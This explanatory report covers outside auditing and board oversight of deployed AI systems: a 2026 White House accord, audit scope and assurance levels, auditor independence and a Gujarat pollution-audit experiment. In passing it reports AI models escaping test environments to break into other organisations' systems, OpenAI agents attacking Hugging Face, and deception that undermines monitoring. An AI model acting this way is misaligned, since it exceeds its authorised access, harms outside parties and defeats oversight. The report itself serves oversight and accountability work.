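# Independent auditing and board oversight of deployed AI systems

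## What an outside audit of a deployed AI system is, and who answers for the system

An audit of an AI system is a systematic check of the system, or of the company that runs it, against stated criteria. These may be the company's own claims, a technical standard or a legal rule. In an outside, or third-party, audit, the auditor is independent of the company. A deployed system is one in real use, and it includes the AI model, the software around it, the company's instructions to the model, the safeguards and the people who operate the system. Examples include hiring tools, credit models, recommender systems and chatbots. Outside auditors usually check a system from time to time, while the company running it has to monitor it day to day. Senior executives and the board of directors are responsible for making sure that the audits and monitoring happen and that someone fixes any problems found.

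### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has all of these parts. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The company signatories were OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

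The commitments apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company is to put four layers in place:

1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (roughly, what they can do and whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the controls must also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
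2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company remedies any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the teams operating the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and which must also see that the company remedies the problems.

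All of this is voluntary. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, and it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The signatories did write that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. They disagreed about how much they had achieved: Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes Amodei calling the pact only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The text also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor and what independence requires, a gap that Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises. (Avani Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assessments.)

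The September text had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The board commitment is weaker, because the companies only "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That statement also names SpaceX where the September text named xAI.

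Companies must hire their auditors by a set date, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the companies have no deadline for putting the safeguards fully into practice, that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover, and that a company faces no clear penalty for missing a date. The schedule also lets a company hire its auditor a month before it has written the minimum standards for its controls, and until then the auditor may have little to judge those controls against.

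### Audits, evaluations and other kinds of check

The White House statement of December describes the job of both the internal team and the external auditor as "to monitor model safety". In the September text, the auditor's job was to assess whether the company's own monitoring works. People in the field often confuse such terms, so a company can do one kind of check and take credit for another.

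A bank might run a customer-service assistant on its website. It pays another company for the use of an AI model instead of training one, writes instructions for the model, and connects it to the bank's fee tables and account records. Several kinds of checks could apply to this assistant.

| Activity | What it looks like at the bank | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Testers put 500 questions about fees and loans to the assistant and score the answers | The bank, the model's developer or a testing firm |
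| Red-teaming | Testers play fraudsters and try to make the assistant reveal another customer's balance | Specialist staff or hired outsiders |
| Monitoring | Software and staff look through live conversations for wrong or unsafe answers | The bank |
| Audit | An auditor takes the bank's claim that the assistant reveals account details only after an identity check, gathers evidence and reports whether the claim holds | The bank's internal auditors or an outside firm |
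| Certification | A certifying body compares the assistant, and the bank's way of running it, with a published standard and issues a certificate | A certification body |
| Inspection | Officials use legal powers to demand records and question staff | The bank's regulator |

An evaluation yields a measurement. If the assistant answers 470 of the 500 questions correctly, it scores 94%. An auditor has to decide whether 94% is good enough, and so needs a claim or a rule to test. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) takes its definition from a recent book by the Marquand House Collective, which describes an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the core claims, expectations or standards that bear on an AI system. Evaluation scores and red-team results are not an audit without such a criterion, but an auditor may use them as evidence, along with conversation logs, computer code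 and interviews with staff.

The Accord blurs this point by allowing the outside party to be an "auditor or evaluator". OpenAI has already used this latitude. On 16 November it signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, and presented the arrangement as meeting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds the claim plausible and praises the choice of assessors, but objects that the arrangement falls short of a stronger pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in September that outside evaluators would get the same access as employees. Whether the work amounts to an audit depends on what the assessors do. Measuring a model's ability to write malicious code, for example, is useful but doesn't assess whether the company's controls would catch the model doing it.

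Certification can combine several of these activities. Desai describes a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, which runs a certification scheme for AI agents. The offering combines SOC 2, an established accountants' examination of a company's controls, with technical testing of the agents.

### Developer and deployer

The bank's assistant involves two companies, a developer and a deployer. The developer built the model and is the only one that can retrain it. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use, here the bank, which wrote the instructions, chose the documents the assistant draws on and holds the logs of its conversations. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it offers ChatGPT to the public using its own models.

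The division matters when something goes wrong. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that an overdraft fee is £5 when it is £15. The model may have invented the figure, or it may have copied it from a fee table that the bank forgot to update. An auditor who examined only the developer would not see the fee table, while one who examined only the bank could find the wrong answer in the logs but might be unable to explain it if the fault lay in the model's training. This is why Diakopoulos argues that auditors may need access to more than one company to examine a whole system, and separates audits of the model, the application and governance (the company's people and procedures), noting that each can help explain what the others find.

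The bank answers to the customer for the assistant because it chose to deploy it. The developer answers to the bank for what it promised about the model. The Accord covers only the developer's side. A bank that builds on a signatory's model gets whatever benefit the developer's controls provide, but no one has promised to audit the bank's instructions, fee table or identity check. Statutes differ in how they divide duties between the two companies.

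### Who does the checking

Auditors classify checks by the checker's relationship to the organisation being examined. In a first-party check, the bank examines its own assistant. In a second-party check, the bank examines the developer as its supplier, either before signing a contract or under a clause in it. The check is still second-party if the bank pays a consultant to do it. In a third-party check, the examiner is a body with no stake in either company's success, though the company under audit often pays for the work. This is one reason auditors' independence needs so much attention.

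First-party work varies greatly in value. Diakopoulos says this depends on the power and independence of the unit that does the work, and would call a product team's review of its own product an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise rather than an audit. Many large companies, especially banks, deal with this by dividing the work among three "lines". At the bank, the first line is the team that runs the assistant, which writes its instructions, watches its conversations and fixes its mistakes. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits (such as no account details without an identity check) and check that the product team keeps to them. The third line is internal audit, whose employees run nothing and set no limits, but test whether the other two groups are doing their jobs.

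Senior management directs the business and answers to the board for the product team and the risk staff. Internal auditors need to be able to report to the board without going through the executives whose work they examine. The board sits above all three lines. Directors decide how much risk the bank will accept, ask whether the reports they receive are complete, and hold executives responsible for fixing problems. They do not read chat logs or run tests. An external auditor is outside the three lines.

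The Accord's layers resemble this scheme but do not quite match it. The people who build and run the models are responsible for the controls. The internal checking team is harder to place. The passage on the board committee mentions "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the team is a form of internal audit. If so, the text seems to give no one the separate job of setting risk limits, and a company could leave that to the same people who are rushing to release the model. A company could also read the text as making the team its risk function, and have no internal audit of AI at all. The external auditor's line of reporting is clearer. Zuckerberg told reporters at the White House that auditors would check the companies' procedures and report back to their boards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump, tech executives release 'morally binding' accord* (2026).

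### Why a test before release is not enough

Suppose the bank tests its assistant in March with 2,000 scripted questions, and it passes. In May the developer retires that version of the model and moves its business customers to a newer one. In June the bank's marketing staff add a paragraph about a new savings account to the assistant's instructions. In July the bank connects a tool that lets the assistant freeze cards and dispute charges. By August fraudsters are sharing phrases that get past the assistant's identity check. The bank's test report from March describes an assistant with a different model, different instructions and fewer tools.

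These changes matter to an auditor for different reasons. The developer switched the model, and the bank may know little about what the new version does differently. The bank itself edited the instructions, and the edit looked trivial, though a new paragraph can alter answers on subjects it never mentions. The tool made errors more serious, because by July a mistaken action could lock customers out of their own money, whereas in June a mistaken answer would only have misinformed them. The fraudsters changed who was using the assistant, so the scripted questions no longer resembled the real ones, even though neither company had changed anything.

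Testing before release is still necessary. Diakopoulos considers it particularly important for high-risk or rare scenarios, and a bank should learn whether its assistant can be tricked into helping a thief before a real theft happens. But such tests reflect the use that testers expect. An audit after release can examine what the system has actually done, and it can take place after an incident, at regular intervals or continuously. Outsiders can examine a system before release only if the company invites them or the law requires the company to let them in. Once the system is public, they have more options. For example, they can ask users of a social media feed to donate records of what it showed them, which gives a more realistic picture than simulated users do. A bank's assistant is harder to study that way because the revealing conversations are behind customers' logins.

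For the most capable models, even the release date is a poor boundary for oversight. Before the Accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from environments meant for evaluation and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents, and Mascellino connects the Accord's language on hacking to these disclosures. It made no difference to the affected organisations that the models were still being tested, so the signatories' promise to monitor models during training as well as deployment makes sense.

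Some certifiers already include retesting in their terms. The offering from AICPA and AIUC requires it every quarter, on the grounds that the risks evolve. At the bank, a quarterly test in early June would have caught the new model, but the card-freezing tool would have gone untested until September, so someone at the bank has to monitor the system between tests.

### What an audit leaves to others

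Suppose an outside auditor runs 400 test conversations and finds that in three of them the assistant revealed an account balance before checking the customer's identity. The auditor reports that the bank's claim is false, but cannot switch the assistant off, rewrite its instructions or notify the customers whose details may have leaked, so the problem remains until the bank acts. The product team has to make the repair, perhaps with the developer's help. An executive has to decide whether the assistant should keep its access to accounts in the meantime, and the board has to find out whether the repair worked.

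A central point for Diakopoulos is that audits produce information but do not guarantee accountability. Regulators, courts, journalists or citizens' groups may use the information if they can obtain and understand it. They can do more with it when the audit is sound, because a company that finds flaws in the auditor's method has more room to dispute what the findings mean. Desai describes such a dispute from the auditor's side. An evaluator finds a serious weakness in a frontier model, and the developer disputes the finding or presses for a narrower scope. The evaluator can stand by the evidence, but the developer decides on further testing, a repair or limits on release.

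A favourable report also has limits. If the audit had confirmed the bank's claim about account details, customers would still not have learned whether the assistant gives sound answers on loans. Diakopoulos cites work by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, who hold that certain effects of AI on society cannot be audited. He adds that some effects become visible only over a long period. For example, if customers in debt stop asking for help because they no longer reach a person, auditors who sample conversations will not see this.

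The Accord says its four layers will give each company, its customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended. However, it names only the board committee as a recipient of the auditors' reports. Unless a company chooses or is legally required to publish the findings, its customers and the public will have to rely on the committee's directors to read the reports and act on them.

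## Fixing the scope, the criteria and the level of assurance

An auditor and a client have to settle several things before any testing starts: what the auditor will examine, over what period, for which risks, against what criteria, for whom, and how sure the auditor must be at the end. Accountants put these terms in a written agreement, usually an engagement letter, and they have rules for drawing it up that predate the current interest in AI. The main rules are in the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard for assurance work on almost anything other than past financial accounts. (The IAASB is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes standards for professional accountants.)

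Under that standard, every engagement has at least three parties: the auditor, the party responsible for what is being examined, and the intended users of the report. The responsible party can be one of the users but not the only one. It helps to identify the users early because they need different things. The directors of the bank in the earlier example want to know how often its assistant fails and why. A customer wants to know whether strangers can get into an account, and a regulator wants to know whether the bank has broken a rule.

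### What the auditor examines

An audit of the bank's assistant could cover the model alone, the whole system or the organisation. To audit the model alone, the auditor would send questions to the developer's model without the bank's instructions or tools. An audit of the system would add those instructions, the fee table and the identity check. An audit of the organisation would also look at how the bank approves changes, who can read stored conversations and what staff do with complaints.

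The agreement also has to name a version, meaning the model, instructions and tools together, and the auditor should confirm that the version under test is the one customers are using. The period covered affects how much evidence the auditor needs. A claim that the identity check was in place on 31 August concerns only that day, while a claim that it worked throughout August requires evidence from the whole month.

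In January 2026 a group of researchers proposed a scheme for auditing frontier AI companies, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors would cover at least four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The researchers checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that it covered all of them except incidents involving other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and incidents that did not cause very significant harm. They deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills that they no longer practise.

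According to the researchers, leading AI companies' safety policies fully cover only information security and partly cover the other three areas. An auditor who tests a company only against its own policy will miss whatever the policy leaves out.

### Turning a vague criterion into a testable claim

Suppose an employer asks an auditor to confirm that its hiring tool is fair. One auditor might compare the shares of men and women the tool puts forward for interview. Another might measure how often it rejects people who would have done the job well. A third might swap the names on identical applications to see whether the scores change. The tool could pass one of these tests and fail the others, so the claim that "the system is fair" is too vague to audit.

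The IAASB requires criteria to be relevant to the users' decisions, complete enough not to omit anything that could change those decisions, neutral, understandable and reliable. Reliable here means that different auditors applying the criteria in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results. "Vague descriptions of expectations" do not qualify. The employer could replace its claim with this one:

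> Among applicants for warehouse jobs whom the tool scored between 1 January and 30 June, the share of women it put forward for interview was at least 80% of the share of men.

The 80% threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US regulators use to spot hiring practices that may disadvantage a group. Say the tool scored 400 men and put 200 forward (50%), and scored 300 women and put 108 forward (36%). The ratio is 36/50, or 0.72, so the claim is false. To meet the threshold, the tool needed to put forward at least 120 women. Any two competent auditors with the same records would agree on this.

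But the new claim is much narrower than the old one. A tool could meet it while choosing the wrong women, or while rejecting most applicants over 60. New York City's law on hiring tools has a similar limitation. *Null Compliance* (2024) explains that the audits it requires look for only one type of bias, disparate impact, and only by race and gender. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says the law appears "scoped too narrowly to meaningfully change employer behavior". Auditors can examine more than the statistic. The audit firm BABL AI developed its hiring-tool audits for the New York law but also focuses on governance and risk assessment, according to *BABL AI*, a case study on the UK government's website.

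A company can take its criteria from a law, a contract or a published standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, or it can write its own. The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they meet the users' needs and come from a law or from a recognised expert body that followed a transparent process. For frontier AI, the AAL researchers found no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of audit criteria. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that even the most mature risk-management discipline left generative and agentic AI out of the 2026 revision of its guidance, citing how new and fast-changing such models are.

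Many auditors will therefore have to use criteria that the company wrote for itself. Auditors hired under the White House Accord may have to do this once the signatories have written their minimum standards. The IAASB allows it if the result does not mislead the users, and has more confidence in an engagement when the users helped to choose the criteria. That seems right to us, because a company that writes its own criteria will rarely choose ones it expects to fail.

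### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable. To give limited assurance on the bank's claim that its assistant reveals account details only after an identity check, an auditor might interview staff, look at complaint totals and read a small number of conversations. If no problem turned up, the auditor would report that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the claim is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also study how the bank designed the identity check, test whether it worked throughout the period and read many more conversations. The auditor could then conclude positively that, "in our opinion", the claim is true in all material respects.

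The IAASB defines reasonable and limited assurance by the risk that the auditor gives the wrong conclusion when the claim is materially false. Reasonable assurance reduces that risk to an "acceptably low level", and limited assurance leaves a higher risk. The standard gives no percentages and leaves the level to professional judgment. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because auditors test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

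Limited assurance can mean anything from a little more than trivial comfort to just under reasonable assurance. Readers of a limited-assurance report therefore need to know what the auditor did, so the report ordinarily summarizes the work in more detail than a reasonable-assurance report does.

Two of the standard's rules stop clients from using limited assurance to get around vague criteria or insufficient evidence. A criterion too vague for reasonable assurance is also too vague for limited assurance, and an auditor who cannot find enough evidence for a reasonable-assurance conclusion may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. One report can still give reasonable assurance on one claim and limited assurance on another, which would suit a bank that cares more about leaked balances than about the assistant's tone.

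### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AALs are meant for companies that develop frontier models. Each level requires more time and deeper access than the one before it, and leaves fewer ways for the auditor to be wrong.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; queries to several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the paperwork; deliberate concealment |
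| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; deeper access to key systems, extensive records, interviews across departments and some continuous monitoring | Negligence; policies that staff ignore in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion; tampered hardware |
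| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The researchers recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, for example those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best at the time. They do not yet recommend AAL-3 or AAL-4 for any company. AAL-4 is for cases where even a very suspicious party has to be convinced, such as checking that the United States and China are both keeping to an AI safety agreement.

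They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

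AAL-1 uses the accountants' term "limited assurance", and its conclusions take a similar form. For example, auditors might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But AAL-2 is not equivalent to reasonable assurance, because the IAASB's levels describe confidence in a claim of any size, while confidence and breadth both increase as the AALs rise. An auditor could spend six weeks on the bank's identity check and reach reasonable assurance about that one claim, but the work would be much narrower than an AAL-2 audit.

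The scales also differ over dishonesty. AAL-1 auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, and AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The IAASB includes intentional misstatements in its definition of misstatement and requires auditors to be sceptical at both of its levels. The AAL researchers acknowledge that some professions would not call AAL-1 work an audit. AAL-4 has no equivalent in accountancy, and the researchers took the idea from the verification of arms-control treaties.

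The bank could not order an AAL audit of its assistant, because the scheme excludes companies that only deploy other people's models. Its auditor would use the accountants' assurance levels instead. The researchers add that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

### One system or the whole company

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the industry body's member companies use outside assessors. The assessors may confirm the developer's own tests, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The report covers assessments of models and their safeguards, and expressly excludes broader AI auditing and regulatory compliance checks.

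The Frontier Model Forum gives several reasons for caution about outside assessment in general, though it does not argue against company-wide audits. Few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely. Without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power. Assessors should get only the information they need, because leaks could expose model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or help people defeat safeguards. These problems would presumably all be worse in an audit of a whole company.

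A narrow assessment can also be more thorough. A biologist can check whether a test of laboratory knowledge covers the step that stops people from making a weapon, or only general microbiology. A generalist team reviewing an entire company might never consider that question.

The AAL researchers' case for a wider scope is that an audit can be right about the system it examined and still mislead people about the company. They describe four ways this happens:

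- The auditor examines the flagship product, while an internal research model with wider permissions goes unexamined.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test.
- Components that are safe separately become unsafe when the company combines them.
- The company guards its public service well and its model weights badly, so a thief can run the stolen model without any of the public safeguards.

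They therefore want auditors to examine internal deployment, security, computing hardware and how the company makes safety decisions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes this as the broadest audit scope in the literature, but objects that nobody has proposed auditing whether the people building the systems understand them.

For frontier developers, the argument for a wide scope is stronger. The incidents in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems began in testing environments, and an audit of the public product would not have covered them. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that reviews of a developer's safety documents show the intended design rather than how things work in operation. Its practical objections still matter, and with so few qualified auditors, a company-wide audit could easily be shallow. A sensible compromise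 is for the auditor to survey the whole company and then choose a few areas to test in depth.

For an ordinary deployer, a narrow audit is often good value, as long as nobody mistakes it for a wide one. The rating scheme in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers some protection against that mistake. It rates each stage of a system's life from 1 to 4, and the lowest rating becomes the overall rating. If lack of access prevents the auditor from rating part of a stage, that stage and the whole system get a 1, so a company cannot raise its score by keeping the auditor away from its weakest area.

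### A scoping statement for the bank's assistant

A statement of scope for the bank might read as follows:

The audit covers the customer-service assistant on a bank's website from 1 to 31 August, including the model version supplied in May, the bank's instructions as edited in June, the account-lookup tool and the identity check. It addresses the risk of disclosing account details to someone other than the account holder. The claim is that the assistant disclosed a balance, transaction, address or card number before the person had entered a valid one-time code in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the conversations in which someone asked for one. The level of assurance is reasonable, and the intended users are the board's risk committee and the bank's regulator. The audit excludes the assistant in the bank's phone app, which has its own instructions; the card-freezing tool; the accuracy of answers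 about fees and loans; the developer's training and security; and access by bank staff to stored conversations.

The phrase "in which someone asked" can decide whether the claim is true. Suppose the website assistant held 20,000 conversations in August, people asked for account details in 4,000 of them, and it disclosed details too early in 12 of those. The failure rate is 3 in 1,000, and the claim is false. If the bank had written "of all conversations", the same 12 failures would come to 0.6 in 1,000, and the claim would have been true. The wording also leaves out cases in which the assistant gives a balance that nobody asked for. A careful auditor would ask the bank to include those cases before signing.

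Now suppose the assistant had only two early disclosures, and the auditor reports that the claim is true. The bank puts "independently audited for security" on its home page. But 80,000 conversations a month take place in the phone app, where the assistant skips the code if the phone is already logged in. Anyone who picks up an unlocked phone can then ask for the balance. The auditor's report contains no false statement, but a customer who relies on the home page is misled about the service most customers use.

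The IAASB addresses this problem. When an engagement covers only part of a larger subject, the auditor may need to consider whether that part meets the users' needs and whether the client is leaving out more significant areas with worse results. The auditor should also consider why the client wants an exclusion and whether it means to use the auditor's name inappropriately. If the client's limits would prevent the auditor from reaching any conclusion, the auditor must normally decline to do the work as an assurance engagement. At the bank, the auditor could insist on including the app. Otherwise, the report's title could specify "website assistant, identity checks only", and the contract could forbid the bank from advertising the result without stating the exclusions.

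### When to audit again

The AAL researchers propose that each certificate should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and should lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes materially. They would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, and releases and incidents as they happen. They acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change must be to require a new audit. The bank and its auditor would do better to settle this in their agreement, to avoid a dispute later.

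| Event at the bank | Why the August result may no longer hold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces or retrains the model | The new version may follow the same instructions differently | Repeat the identity-check tests before relying on the result |
| The bank connects a new tool or data source | The assistant has a new way to disclose or change something | Extend the scope to the new tool or data |
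| The bank changes the identity check or the instructions about it | The auditor tested a different control | Audit the claim again |
| The bank offers the assistant to a new group, such as business customers | The August conversations do not represent the new users | Draw a new sample |
| Staff confirm a serious leak, or fraudsters share a phrase that defeats the check | The control has failed | Investigate at once, and audit again after the repair |
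| A relevant law or standard changes | The claim may test the wrong thing | Rewrite the claim, then audit against it |
| Twelve months pass | Small changes have accumulated | Carry out a full audit |

The auditor should not have to return for every edit like June's paragraph about the savings account. The bank could run a fixed set of identity-check tests after each edit and call the auditor only if the results get worse. A change of model is harder to handle because the developer makes it, and the bank may not notice. The bank's contract should require the developer to give notice of any new version early enough for the bank to repeat the tests before customers start using it.

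## Choosing an auditor and keeping the auditor independent

A precise claim and a sensible schedule for retesting are of little use if the auditor has too much to lose by reporting that the claim is false. The bank in the earlier example needs an auditor who knows how to test its assistant and would lose nothing by finding a fault.

### What independence consists of

Auditors should have no financial stake in the result, most obviously shares in the company they audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposed the AI Assurance Levels, says that a lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the company and that everyone else on the team should disclose any they hold. It lets other team members hold shares because many experts on frontier models own shares in the companies that build them, and former employees of a private company can find it hard to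 sell theirs at short notice.

Fees also give an auditor a financial stake in its client. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. Frontier AI has so few developers that this rule would be hard to follow. A firm that worked only for the six signatories of the White House Accord and charged them equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of clients.

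Auditors also should not check their own work. If a firm advised the bank on its identity check in the spring and audited the check in August, reporting a flaw would mean admitting its own mistake. A similar problem arises when people change jobs, so many professions impose a cooling-off period. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of an AI company help with a narrow technical question, but not lead the audit.

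The auditor also needs to be free to publish unfavorable findings. Developers of frontier models usually negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each assessor, and sometimes nobody discloses who the assessor was. Some secrecy is reasonable. For example, the bank's auditor should not publish a phrase that defeats the identity check. But the contract should let the auditor say publicly that the claim failed, and correct the bank if it misquotes the report.

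The hardest part of keeping an auditor independent is protecting it from dismissal. A contract can forbid the bank from tying the auditor's fee to the result, but the bank can still hire someone else next year. With frontier models, losing access may matter as much as losing fees, because an evaluator who annoys a developer may not get to test its next model. According to Senator Jerry McNerney's office, in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the evaluation group METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack by OpenAI's own AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An investigator who needs free credits depends on the company that provides them, even though they are not a fee.

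A buyer can put the following questions to an auditor before signing. A sceptical reader can look for the answers in the published report.

| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The executive whose product is under audit |
| Does anyone on the team own shares in the company? | The lead auditor does, or nobody will say |
| How much of the auditor's income comes from this company? | More than about 15%, with no explanation |
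| Did the auditor design, build or advise on anything it is now checking? | Yes |
| Has anyone on the team worked for the company in the past year, or applied for a job there? | Yes, and that person leads the work |
| Does any payment depend on the result? | Yes, including a bonus for a certificate |
| Who can end the audit early? | Management, without giving a reason |
| Who decides what outsiders may read? | The company can edit or withhold the conclusions |
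| Has anyone checked this auditor's past work? | No |
| Who on the team has tested this kind of system before? | The auditor cites only the firm's general reputation |

### The Gujarat experiment

Good answers to such questions do not guarantee honest audits if the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no audit market that worked differently. They tested an alternative in a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

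Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the regulator. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. The researchers concluded that auditors often did not take all the readings.

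The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that had to hire private auditors. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and nothing from the plant.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
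4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers had the colleges back-check some of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For suspended particles, a major air pollutant, they reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the back-checks found that 59% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they would look compliant without attracting attention.

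The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

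Pollution also fell, and about six months after the last audit visits it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The drop was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues defend the larger figure because those plants had a record of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

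The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could undermine the flat fee by bribing the auditor, and back-checks alone would do little if auditors could still win business by being known as lenient.

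### How far the result applies to AI

AI auditors face the same basic conflict of interest, so the finding that the same firms behaved differently under different rules probably applies to them too. If so, a code of ethics or a list of approved auditors will do little while companies can still seek out a lenient auditor.

Back-checks would work for some AI audits. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method. At the bank, a second auditor could read a random sample of the same stored conversations, or repeat a fixed set of tests on the same version of the assistant. A judgment about whether a developer has a sound safety culture is much harder to back-check.

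Random assignment needs a supply of auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and they offered to do more audits than the experiment needed. Frontier AI has no similar supply of auditors. Auditors of frontier developers also need time to learn how each company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors need that time.

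The plants also had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. No one has comparable power over a company that breaks its promises under the Accord, so more truthful audits might do less to change its behavior.

Audits of hiring tools in New York City may be the closest match in AI, because the law requires a numerical test that a second auditor can recalculate from the same records. The city could assign auditors at random, pay them from a fund and have another firm repeat a fifth of the calculations. This would make the numbers more accurate but would not widen the law's narrow scope.

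### Other ways to pay

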